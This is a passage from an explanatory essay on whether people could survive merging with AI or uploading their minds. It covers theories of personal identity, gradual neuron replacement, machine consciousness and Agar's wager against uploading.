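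The case is less clear if the artificial neurons send their processing to a distant computer by radio. Halfway through, the patient's thinking would happen partly in the skull and partly in a data centre. Still, the move would happen one neuron at a time, without anything like Fernando's jump. The condition rules out surviving scan-and-copy uploading but not gradual replacement in place, so anyone who thinks gradual replacement kills people needs a different argument.

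### Brain drain

Schneider's other argument, which she explained to Horgan in the interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, is that if the self depends on a well-functioning brain, a person who replaces too much of it with microchips will at some point kill themselves. In August 2019, a month after Neuralink presented its plans for implants, she wrote in the *Financial Times* that merging with AI could be "suicide for the human mind". People could use chips to become more intelligent, she wrote, "but there will be a point at which you end your life" (quoted in Futurism). She called this "brain drain".

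The *Financial Times* article also used a story by Greg Egan, "Learning to Be Me" (1990), in which doctors implant a small computer called the jewel in every newborn's head. The jewel learns to imitate the brain, and by adulthood its responses match the brain's exactly. People then have the brain removed and let the jewel run the body. According to a web post that quotes the article, Schneider asked readers to assume that the jewel works perfectly and say whether they are the brain or the jewel. She doubted that they could ever be the jewel.

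The jewel has more in common with *Mindscan* than with a gradual merger, even though it spends decades in the owner's head. During those decades the brain and the jewel do the same job, and each has its own unbroken path through space and time. Removing the brain ends one path and lets the other continue. In Moravec's operation, the artificial parts do some of the thinking and the remaining neurons do the rest, so the patient has only one working brain at any stage. An argument from duplication therefore works against the jewel but not against Moravec's operation.

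Brain drain is supposed to cover both. Its main weakness is that nobody can say when it would happen. Schneider said in TNW's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019) that replacing a small amount of brain tissue with chips would do no great harm. Crediting Parfit, she added that nobody can say how much would be too much. A limit of 15% would be as arbitrary as one of 75%.

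Parfit imagined a range of operations, from one in which surgeons replace a few of his cells to one in which they replace all of them, following a blueprint of Greta Garbo at the age of 30, so that the patient wakes up with her body and memories. The first patient is obviously Parfit and the last obviously isn't. If every case had a definite answer, two cases somewhere in between would differ by only a handful of cells, yet Parfit would be alive in one and dead in the other. He found this incredible, and concluded that in the middle of the range the question "Would it be me?" has no answer, even for someone who knows every fact about the patient's cells and memories.

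The lack of a sharp line doesn't make full replacement safe. Some men are bald, even though nobody can name the hair whose loss made them bald. Likewise, if brain-based materialism is true, replacing the whole brain is fatal even if there is no exact point at which the person dies. But because the boundary is vague, a customer of the Center for Mind Design couldn't rely on a fixed limit, such as 30%, to stop in time.

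Schneider also tried to turn the spectrum into an argument against patternism. She imagines a patient who has 1% of their neurons replaced with silicon at each visit to the doctor. At the end the patient is made entirely of new material, like the astronaut's replica, so the patient must be a replica too. But after the first visit the patient was clearly still the same person. Since no single visit could have turned that person into a replica, she concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

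This argument is weaker than the one from *Mindscan*. The astronaut's replica was someone else because the astronaut could have been standing on Earth at the same time, but there is never a second candidate for being the patient. New material alone can't make the patient a replica either, because Schneider accepts Kurzweil's point that bodies replace their material all the time. She needs the further claim that a person can't survive a change from neurons to silicon, which brain-based materialists believe but patternists have no reason to grant.

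### The case for gradual replacement

Chalmers uses almost the same series of operations to reach the opposite conclusion. Doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit every month for 100 months, and each circuit does exactly what the old tissue did. Let Dave*n* be the patient after *n* months, with Dave0 as the original Dave:

1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*n*+1 is the same person as Dave*n*.
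2. If that is true at every step, Dave100 is the same person as Dave.

Conclusion: Dave100 is Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity, the rule that caused trouble for Locke. The first is hard to deny, because anyone who denies it can be asked about smaller and smaller steps until they have to say that replacing a single neuron may kill someone. Neurons die in everyone's head all the time, so people without implants would be at risk too.

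An opponent can say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave survives almost completely each month but less and less over the years. Chalmers accepts that this is possible, but asks why anyone should believe it about replacing brain matter with silicon and not about the brain's ordinary replacement of its own matter. If it were true of both, everyone would already be dying gradually in the same way.

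His second argument doesn't depend on counting steps. Suppose Dave stays awake throughout. Replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt his consciousness, so his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, and therefore through the whole process. That makes it a single stream of consciousness, which belongs to a single person. This is the strongest argument for gradual replacement, because the end of consciousness is what most people fear about death. It works only if the artificial neurons keep consciousness going, and a biological theorist of consciousness would deny that they do.

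Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives when it takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the doctors replace his whole brain at once, which is very close to destructive uploading. This plausible argument implies that destructive uploading is survival, but the argument about BioDave and DigiDave implies that it is death, so at least one argument must be unsound. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that people could survive gradual uploading. His instincts also favour survival in the destructive case, but he would hesitate before trying it.

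Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic about gradual destructive uploading too, because they think it raises the same issues as the instant kind. In Clowes and colleagues' volume, they add that a person seems less likely to survive an enhancement the more radical it is, the faster it happens, and the more it changes the underlying material. They don't claim to know where survival ends, and they write that, for all anyone knows, a single neural prosthesis could be too sharp a break.

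Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that the speed of replacement doesn't matter, though this is disputed. Replacing a brain's neurons at 1,000 per second would take about 1,000 days. One can imagine speeding this up step by step until it is instantaneous, and no particular speed seems to be the point at which the process would start killing people. They concluded that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy uploading either both preserve the person or both fail to.

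Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of replacement matters for everything else. A car is still the same car if its parts are replaced over the years, but not if a mechanic throws them all away and assembles the same model from new ones. Weber attributes this to immanent causation, in which a lasting object causes its own later states. New parts take time to become working parts of the old object, so replacing parts too quickly breaks the causal chain.

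A simple model shows how. An object has 100 parts, surgeons replace *r* of them in each unit of time, and a new part needs three units to settle in. Once the process is under way, 3*r* parts are still new at any moment, so the share of the object's next state that comes from settled parts is:

1 − 3*r*/100

This is 97% at one part per unit, 85% at five, and 70% at ten. At 34 parts per unit, the last original part is gone before the first new one has settled in, so nothing of the old object is left to absorb the replacements. Scan-and-copy uploading resembles this extreme case, because a new brain starts up all at once.

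Weber's account gives a principled reason to prefer gradual replacement and explains why an unbroken path matters. But nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become part of a brain, so a surgeon couldn't use the account to judge how fast is too fast. The account also assumes that a brain can turn into a silicon one and remain the same piece of "mental hardware". A strict brain-based materialist would say that a machine has replaced the brain.

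One biological theory is more favorable to gradual replacement than brain-based materialism is. Some philosophers believe that a person is a living human organism and the brain is just one of its organs. Weber points out that, if they are right, the organism could survive losing its biological brain, much as it can survive losing a kidney. Scan-and-copy uploading that destroyed the whole body would still be fatal.

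### Does survival require identity?

Parfit accepted that a duplicate isn't the same person as the original, but he didn't think this mattered much. Suppose surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different body. If only one operation succeeded, and the surviving half kept his memories and character, he would presumably live on in that body. If both succeeded, he couldn't be both patients, because they would be two different people. It would still be strange to call this as bad as death, because each patient would have everything that counts as survival when only one operation succeeds.

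Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, which he called relation R. Relation R usually comes with identity, but it can hold between one person and two successors. On this view, the android is related to Jake in the way he had reason to want, whether or not it is Jake. Chalmers considers this the uploading optimist's best reply to the duplication problem. But he notes that if Dave survives equally as BioDave and DigiDave, it is unclear why BioDave should keep the house and the friends.

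*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman is hard to reconcile with transhumanists' defense of uploading. People usually want to enjoy the longer life and greater mind themselves, which makes sense only if personal survival matters in the ordinary way. But to show that uploading is possible, transhumanists say that identity is just a matter of patterns. If Parfit is right, personal survival on that view no longer matters in the way they need.

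A follower of Parfit could give up the original motive and keep others. Someone who wants a book finished or a child looked after has good reason to want a successor with the same aims. Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) offers a similar consolation by distinguishing types from tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Walker accepts that uploading loses the token, this particular individual, but holds that it saves the type. He thinks a person might have good reason to accept that loss, though Jake on the moon would probably not think it worth accepting.

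Branching accounts are more optimistic. In a 2015 article, Michael Cerullo argued that consciousness continues wherever psychological structure does, even in two places. Jake would then continue as both the man on the moon and the android. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, likewise challenges the common assumption that the stream of consciousness stays with the original body and a new one starts in the upload. *Mindscan* relies heavily on this assumption, because the reader follows the man who climbs out of the scanner. If the android told a chapter, it would describe lying down ill and waking up cured.

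But if both branches are strictly identical to Jake, the contradiction returns, because they are not identical to each other. A defender of branching can say that "continues as" is a looser relation than identity, which brings the view close to Parfit's. David Lewis suggested instead that there were two people all along, who shared a single body until they separated. This preserves the logic of identity, but it means the number of people in the scanner depends on what the technicians do afterwards.

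Robert Nozick, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), openly accepted that kind of dependence. On his theory, a person continues as whichever later being is their closest continuer, provided it is close enough and nothing else ties with it. He illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. In his example, three of its twenty members go on meeting in Istanbul, believing the others are dead, and they seem to be the Vienna Circle. They then learn that nine others have been meeting in America all along, and that group has the better claim to be the Circle.

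Applied to uploading, the theory implies that the android is Jake if the scan destroys his brain, and someone else if it doesn't. This blocks Schneider's argument about the astronaut, because the fate of one candidate now affects the identity of the other. The theory also has the bizarre result that if a technician forgets to destroy the brain, the android who would have been Jake is someone else, although nothing about the android is different. Chalmers notes that some will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on such outside facts.

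### Devices that add without replacing

None of these arguments applies to an implant such as Noland Arbaugh's. The implant doesn't create a second Arbaugh, so there is no duplication problem. He never jumps from one place to another, and he keeps his brain, which is what brain-based materialists say he is. The same is true of someone with a bidirectional implant that produces a feeling of touch, and of someone who relies heavily on a chatbot. The brain drain argument depends on losing the brain, and all three people keep theirs.

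Psychological theories give some reason to worry, because a device can change a mind without removing any tissue. Schneider asks whether a law student would survive as the same person after getting a chip that expands working memory, or whether anyone would after gaining a new sense such as echolocation. She contrasts erasing a few bad chess habits, which may be harmless, with erasing all memories of childhood, which on a psychological theory seems to remove something essential. Turner and Schneider recommend devices that supplement intact tissue, but they warn that a person might not survive very radical additions.

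These cases are much less threatening than replacement. On Parfit's test, a working-memory chip would threaten identity only if it broke half of the ordinary links between one day and the next, and a student who woke up with a better memory would still know their friends, their plans and their own past. People who go blind or learn to read late in life also change what their minds can do, and we still regard them as the same people. A device that rewrote memories on a large scale could threaten identity, but the danger would come from the changes to memory, and a drug or a brain injury that caused the same changes would raise the same question.

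Turner and Schneider see a subtler risk under narrative theories, which hold that being the same person also requires a story connecting the parts of one's life. They discuss lifelogs, such as a record of the wearer's days that software can assemble from pictures taken by a small camera worn around the neck. If identity depends on memory, a lifelog could strengthen it by preserving experiences the wearer would have forgotten. But under a narrative theory, a lifelog could weaken identity if people have to write their own stories and the software does it for them. Turner and Schneider leave open whether it would instead help people tell those stories.

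## Would the merged being be conscious?

Chalmers's case for gradual replacement works only if the artificial neurons keep the patient conscious. Schneider's second reason for comparing radical mergers to suicide is that they might not. As she puts it in Nautilus, if AI cannot be conscious, then putting a microchip in place of the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would "end your life as a conscious being". A zombie would walk out of the clinic, talking about how well it felt. This worry is separate from brain drain, because a fully conscious being could still be somebody else. Written out in steps, with the two doubtful premises marked, the argument is:

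1. A person's experiences depend on particular parts of the brain.
2. Merging replaces those parts with microchips. (Doubtful)
3. Microchips cannot support consciousness, whatever they compute. (Doubtful)
4. The microchips make the body speak and act just as the old parts did.

Conclusion: the merged being would behave like the customer but have no experiences.

If premise 4 is true, the clinic could keep performing the operation for years without anyone knowing that it had failed. Otherwise, the patient might fall into a coma, and everyone would know.

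### Which parts of the brain matter?

Premise 2 is true of destructive uploading and complete gradual replacement, since neither leaves any brain tissue in use, but it is false of Noland Arbaugh's implant, which replaces no brain tissue. An AI connected to an intact brain could be as unconscious as a pocket calculator without threatening its user's experiences.

Between these extremes, where the replaced neurons are matters more than how many there are. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet the few people born without one are clumsy but plainly conscious. But a small injury to the brainstem can put someone into a coma. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides can't form new memories of their lives, but they still see, hear and feel pain, so an artificial hippocampus is unlikely to make anyone lose consciousness.

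Researchers disagree about which parts of the cortex underlie consciousness. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of fine wine that by June 2023 someone would have clearly identified the brain activity that underlies consciousness. Koch explains in Scientific American that he lost because a test of two leading theories produced partly conflicting evidence about which areas are responsible for the experience of seeing a face. He thinks the evidence counted against a central role for the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, but he has long favoured the theory that gives this area less importance.

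Without an agreed map of the brain areas responsible for consciousness, a surgeon couldn't promise to avoid them. Schneider told Horgan that if microchips are the wrong material, people should be very careful about adding even one. She also said that replacement might diminish someone's conscious life without ending it. For example, a chip in the area that handles colour might let its owner sort ripe tomatoes from green ones while seeing only grey. Consciousness would then be what she calls a "design ceiling" on enhancement. People who wanted to stay conscious would have to stop before the chips reached the areas responsible for it, and machines without that limit might still outthink them.

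### Simulated storms and living brains

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for premise 3 in 1980, when he said that a simulated brain would not produce a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm would not make anyone wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report led from Google DeepMind, replies that this comparison assumes minds are like rainstorms, when they might be more like money, which is still real when it is digital.

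His point also applies more easily to an upload than to a chip inside a head. An artificial heart moves real blood rather than simulating pumping, and an artificial neuron would similarly have to detect and release real chemicals wherever it met living cells. Searle could answer that we know what a heart has to do but not which of a neuron's powers produce experience, so an engineer wouldn't know which ones to copy.

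In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this biological naturalism. Digital computers manipulate symbols according to rules, and the result depends only on the order of the steps, not on how long each one takes. Brains also contain electric fields that vary continuously, chemicals that drift between cells, and events whose exact timing may matter. A computer can approximate these but generally can't reproduce them exactly. Other biological functions, such as metabolism, need particular materials. If consciousness depends on anything of this kind, running the right program on a chip won't be enough to produce it.

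Seth connects consciousness with staying alive. On his "beast machine" theory, as Chandaria and colleagues describe it, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body to keep quantities such as blood sugar within safe limits, and people experience these predictions as moods, pains and other feelings. Neither a chatbot nor an upload on a server has a body to keep alive. The customer halfway through Merge is a harder case, because their silicon cortex might still be helping to regulate a living heart and gut. If experience depends on regulating a living body, the customer may stay conscious, but if it depends on the metabolism of neurons, replacing them with chips could end it.

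Chandaria and colleagues also discuss a 2026 proposal by Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who argue that the brain's activity can't be divided into separate levels. Processes in a single ion channel and rhythms across the entire brain affect one another, whereas engineers design computers so that software doesn't depend on what individual transistors do. A chip that copied only a neuron's incoming and outgoing signals would leave out much of this interaction. But Milinkovic and Aru allow that some non-biological material might work in the same way, and Seth also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, so neither proposal supports premise 3 for every possible artificial part.

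Using biology to predict zombies raises another difficulty. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) describes a reply to Seth by the neuroscientist Steve Fleming and the philosopher Nick Shea. They argue that planning and imagination might also depend on overlooked biological details, and that it is arbitrary to suspect this only of consciousness. If these abilities do depend on such details, a patient whose chip lacked them would become confused or stop making plans. The doctors would notice, so premise 4 would be false. A zombie is possible only if the missing biology affects experience but not behavior.

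### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more exact reason to think this could happen. According to IIT, a system's consciousness depends on how its physical parts affect one another. Φ (phi) measures how much of this cause-and-effect structure would be lost if the system were divided where the division does the least damage. For example, two switches might each move to the position the other held a second ago. Cutting the link between them would stop each switch's past from determining the other's future, so Φ is above zero. If each switch's position depended only on its own previous position, separating them would change nothing and Φ would be zero.

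In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to a network of four on-off units that fed back into one another, and to a 117-unit computer that simulated it. Both produced the same outputs, but Chandaria and colleagues report that the network had a Φ of 391.25 ibits, the theory's unit for Φ, while the computer scored less than 6. Findlay and colleagues showed that the computer's low score did not depend on what it was simulating. They conclude that, according to IIT, a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly every neuron in their brain, without having their experiences.

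A feedback loop in software need not be a feedback loop in the hardware. An ordinary processor carries out instructions in sequence, using the same circuits for all of them. When it simulates two neurons that excite each other, no two parts of the chip affect each other that way. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Koch had already denied that a digitally simulated brain would be conscious.

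IIT therefore makes the choice of hardware critical. The circuits of neuromorphic chips physically imitate the layout of neurons, and Chandaria and colleagues think that such chips could in principle have a high Φ. Suppose that one patient receives a separate device for every neuron, with physical connections between the devices, and another receives devices linked by radio to an ordinary data centre that does their processing. On IIT, the first patient might stay conscious while the second became a zombie, though neither would report any difference. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), some people who work on preserving the dead for later revival expect that an emulation might need neuromorphic hardware to count as a revival.

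IIT has strange consequences of its own. Chandaria and colleagues show a lattice of six on-off units with a Φ of 11,452 ibits, more than 1,900 times the limit for the 117-unit computer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that, under IIT, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted the result, but most people would take it as a sign that something is wrong with the theory. IIT is also hard to test, because engineers can replace a network that has feedback with one that has none, which reduces Φ to zero but leaves the outputs the same over a given period. IIT is a serious reason to doubt that an upload on an ordinary computer would be conscious, but it is not strong enough to establish premise 3.

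### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists reject premise 3 because they think consciousness depends on what a system does, both internally and in its outward behaviour, and not on what it is made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a version of this view in which any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. A description of a system's organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs, but not the material of the parts.

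The view that the right organisation is enough for consciousness has strange consequences. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China passing messages in a way that reproduced the organisation of a brain, and found it absurd that this would create an additional mind. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd for a lump of neurons to have experiences, yet it does. Since neither intuition settles the question, he asks what would happen to those experiences if a brain were gradually turned into a silicon copy.

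Surgeons replace his neurons with chips, one by one. Neighbouring chips communicate digitally, so they need to handle chemical signals only where they meet living cells. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain. The resulting being, which he calls Robot, has parts that affect one another in exactly the same pattern as the original neurons did.

Suppose, as believers in premise 3 do, that Robot has no experiences. The original patient did have them, so they must have vanished at some point during the replacement. If they vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron ended all of the patient's conscious experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Surgeons could even narrow the change down to a few molecules. Chalmers finds this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has such jumps.

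The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. Joe talks enthusiastically about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only faint pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, but he hears only a distant rumble and feels only a twinge. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience "qualia", so this is called the fading qualia argument.

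Chalmers finds the absurdity in Joe's case rather than Robot's. Robot is wrong about having experiences, but that isn't so strange if there is no conscious subject to be mistaken. Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention, yet he is mistaken about almost everything he feels. Chalmers admits that this isn't a contradiction, but argues that it would be a bizarre way for the world to work, since conscious beings whose minds work properly can generally judge what their own experiences are like. People with certain brain injuries insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is as good as it was before the surgery.

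Searle had described a more frightening possibility, in which the patient realises that their sight is failing and wants to cry out but can't, and instead hears themselves calmly say that they see a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient couldn't have these new thoughts, because panic would have to change what happens in the brain, and by hypothesis everything in the brain proceeds as it would if the patient were enjoying the game.

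### The switch

In the dancing qualia argument, the change is sudden. The premise is again that silicon alters experience, so somewhere between the full brain and Robot there are two stages that differ by at most a tenth of the brain but feel noticeably different. An apple looks red at one stage and blue at the other. Surgeons give the patient who sees red a silicon backup of the part that differs, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the backup in control.

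When someone flips the switch, the apple turns from red to blue in the patient's experience. Flipping it back and forth makes the experienced colour alternate. Yet the patient, who is staring at the apple, notices nothing, because the backup sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the neurons did. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case, because the change is large and immediate. He limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain because switching half of it might create a new person, whose failure to notice a change wouldn't be surprising.

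The argument also counts against the possibility that replacement would produce a zombie, a being that behaves like the patient but has no experience. If full replacement removed all experience, some smaller replacement would make experience much dimmer. Flipping the switch back and forth could then make all of the patient's experience fade and return without their noticing.

### Replies to Chalmers

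In his neuron-replacement argument, Chalmers allows that there could be a smooth range of cases between full consciousness and none, but argues for a separate reason that the middle cases are implausible. Some critics instead present the argument as an induction. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as claiming that replacing one neuron leaves the person's consciousness unchanged, so repeating the step until none remain does too. That version is easy to reject, because the same reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap.

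A better reply is that introspection isn't reliable enough to support the argument. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a case in which the signal returning to the front of the brain stays exactly the same after the switch. He sees nothing absurd in introspection then missing a real change in experience. If the brain areas that produce judgments about experience receive the same information as before, they will produce the same judgment, whether or not the experience has changed. We are confident that people notice large changes because in ordinary life a change in experience normally comes with a change in the signals, a connection the surgeons have deliberately broken here.

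Chalmers points out a problem with this reply. The molecules in everyone's neurons are constantly replaced while the neurons go on doing the same work. If a change of material can alter experience without anyone noticing, people's experiences may already be changing unnoticed. A defender of biology can answer that swapping one carbon atom for another is a much smaller change than swapping a cell for a chip, but then has to explain which changes of material affect experience.

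Believers in IIT can accept that someone like Joe could exist. On their theory, the chips would change the brain's physical cause-and-effect structure even if the patient's judgments stayed the same, so people's experience could differ from what they believe about it. This position is consistent, but it weakens the evidence for IIT, since researchers test theories of consciousness largely by asking people what they experience.

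In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle could be true without showing that a silicon brain would be conscious. The principle covers only systems with the same organisation as a conscious brain, and the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. A complete silicon replacement would then be impossible to build. Attempting one would be dangerous, but the patient would visibly malfunction rather than become an undetectable zombie.

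The arguments make it more likely than not that an exact replacement would preserve experience, but Merge, a product in Schneider's imaginary shop, isn't an exact replacement. It augments every mental function while moving it to the cloud, so it changes the customer's functional organisation as well as the material. Even if the first exact copy of a brain region is conscious, Chalmers's principle doesn't guarantee that the improved version will be. Chalmers also concedes that a change of speed could alter experience, because surgeons can't switch between a neural circuit and one that runs a thousand times faster to test it. He considers such an effect unlikely, and suggests running the experiment on a slowed-down copy.

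### Asking the merged being

The obvious way to find out is to ask the customer afterwards. Chalmers says that there would be no point in carrying out his own experiment, because everyone knows what he would report: a constant shade of red. He thinks the report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But if the chips reproduce the organisation of the brain exactly, he would say the same thing whether he was right or wrong. The effect of a report on the odds that someone is conscious is:

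odds after = odds before × P(report if conscious) / P(report if zombie)

When the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who was 70% confident that the customer would be conscious should still be 70% confident after a long and moving conversation.

Chatbots' statements about their own consciousness are poor evidence. *The New AI Consciousness Paper* explains that chatbots imitate human writing, in which people almost always describe themselves as conscious, while companies instruct them to deny it. A merged being might have no such training or instructions. Its report would pass every test of sincerity, but we still couldn't tell from it whether the being was conscious, because a zombie, which acts like a person but has no experiences, would say the same thing.

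Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, proposes the chip test. Surgeons would put a chip in a part of the brain that underlies conscious experience, such as an area involved in vision, and ask the patient whether anything was missing. If the patient noticed no loss, that would be a reason to think chips made of that material can support consciousness in the right surroundings. Researchers could repeat the test with other materials, since silicon might pass where carbon nanotubes failed. Nobody can run the test yet, because no chip can take over the work of such an area.

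If a patient did report a loss, the cause would be unclear. The material might be unable to support experience, or the chip might be badly built and send the wrong signals. If a patient reported no loss, the problem with Chalmers's experiment would arise again. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call this an "audience problem". The people who want a test doubt that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, and the same doubt should make them distrust what a patient with a chip says.

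The test could still persuade someone who suspects, like Fleming and Shea, that biology may matter to function as well as to experience. Suppose this person thinks an unconscious chip has a 50% chance of copying the old tissue's behaviour perfectly, and a conscious chip is certain to. A perfect result then doubles the odds that the chip is conscious, so 70% confidence would rise to about 82%. The result would change almost nothing for a believer in IIT, who expects unconscious hardware to copy behaviour easily. Even a convincing pass wouldn't show that a brain with no living tissue was conscious, because the test covers only one chip surrounded by living tissue.

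Schneider also worked with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner to develop a test for consciousness in AI systems. Researchers keep the system from learning about human consciousness and then ask, for example, whether it can imagine existing after its parts are destroyed. A system that grasped such ideas without reading about them would be a candidate for consciousness. An upload couldn't take this test, because it would start with a lifetime of human memories.

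### The dispute in 2026

Public arguments about machine consciousness are mostly about chatbots and their successors. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents two opposing views. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for sophisticated thought and potentially consciousness in AI is growing rapidly. He expects many researchers, perhaps most, to see AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and must stay that way if humanity is to flourish. Both could turn out to be right, because Shevlin is predicting what researchers will believe, while Suleyman is stating what he takes to be a fact about AI.

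Other denials go further. According to *Don't dethrone consciousness*, the Pope has declared that no future AI could be conscious, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made a secular version of the argument in *The Atlantic*. Schneider takes a middle position in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, denying that chatbots are conscious but considering some other existing systems serious contenders. AI researchers are more open to the possibility of conscious AI than Suleyman is. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 of them, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100.

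Seth, Block and Tononi recently argued in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume it isn't. Fleming objects that they define intelligence as anything a system does, so no ability that a scientist could measure in a machine can count as evidence of consciousness. He points out that researchers have learned about human consciousness by studying abilities, such as people's capacity to monitor their own thinking. The three also reach their conclusion for different reasons. Seth emphasises life, Tononi emphasises physical cause and effect, and Block suspects that the brain's particular electrochemical mechanisms may matter. They agree about ordinary computers but might disagree about a brain rebuilt from neuromorphic chips.

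Chandaria and colleagues tried to work out how much of the disagreement comes from theory and how much from evidence. They listed 37 signs of consciousness at five levels, from outward behaviour down to an organism's relationship with its surroundings, and combined them in a probability model. A healthy human scored 100% and a thermostat 0%. With equal weight on each level, a generous reading of the evidence about current language models gave about 40%, and a sceptical reading gave 0.5%. The choice of theory mattered about as much. Putting most of the weight on behaviour and computation raised the generous estimate to 79%, while putting most of it on bodies and environments lowered that estimate to 10%. The team chose the inputs, so these figures only illustrate how the model works.

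In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel claims to prove that no testable, non-trivial theory of consciousness can count current language models as conscious. He imagines replacing a model with a different program that gives the same answers, such as the shortest one possible. If a theory classifies only one of the two as conscious, it conflicts with the evidence, because their answers are identical. If it must always classify them the same way, it depends only on the answers and is trivial. Hoel thinks that theories based on continual learning avoid this problem, because brains keep learning and current language models don't. His argument may show that nobody could ever confirm that a chatbot is conscious, but a chatbot could still have experiences that can't be detected using any testable theory.

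### Chatbots and uploads

Whether chatbots are conscious doesn't settle whether merged humans would be. A language model develops whatever internal organisation helps it predict text, whereas an accurate upload has the organisation of a brain that was already conscious. A functionalist can therefore deny that any chatbot is conscious and still be confident that an upload would be. Hoel's argument also doesn't apply to an upload that goes on learning, though it might apply to one whose operators had frozen its connections.

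| Theory | Today's chatbots | Accurate upload on ordinary computers | Brain rebuilt from neuromorphic chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Disputed | Conscious | Conscious, if the organisation is the same |
| Integrated information theory | Almost certainly not conscious | Little or no consciousness | Possibly conscious |
| Biological naturalism | Very unlikely to be conscious | Unlikely to be conscious | More plausible the more the parts resemble living cells |

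Some objections to conscious AI apply equally to uploads. In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) argues that software can never be conscious because people can copy it, reset it and run it again, whereas a living thing changes irreversibly. An upload is also software, and being able to back it up is one of its main attractions. But it is hard to see why the possibility of a backup should matter. If someone invented a perfect brain scanner, people who had never been scanned would not stop having experiences.

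In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on digital minds, the median participant gave a 90% probability that computers capable of experience are possible in principle. Some participants cited gradual replacement as a reason. Only 66 people answered, and those who doubt that digital minds are possible may be less likely to specialise in them. The question also covered every possible computer system, so the result is weak evidence about whether the first upload a company sells would be conscious.

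That upload might not be accurate, especially if researchers had used machine learning to fill gaps in the scan. Chalmers's arguments concern systems that share a brain's organisation, so they wouldn't apply to an upload that spoke like the customer but worked differently inside, much as a chatbot trained on the customer's letters would.

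## Is it rational to merge when survival is uncertain?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks a customer at the Center for Mind Design can decide without waiting for philosophers to agree on what a person is or whether a chip can support experience. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work, because they would die if it failed and gain little if it succeeded, compared with someone who stayed biological and used other enhancements.

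### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, presents the argument as a bet between Kurzweil and Searle, who denied that running a program could produce a mind. Agar calls it Searle's Wager and models it on Pascal's Wager, which advises doubters to try to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs the inconvenience of going to church.

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is you | Searle is right: the upload has no experiences |
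|---|---|---|
| Stay biological | You live, with the enhancements a living brain can use | You live, with the enhancements a living brain can use |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, with much greater enhancements | You are dead, and a machine has taken your place |

Uploading is better only if Kurzweil is right, so the case for it depends heavily on how much better it would be. Agar expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will have made the alternative of not uploading very attractive. He uses the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which new therapies add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Agar thinks this will probably come before uploading, which would require a complete understanding of the brain and a way to turn all of its relevant activity into computation.

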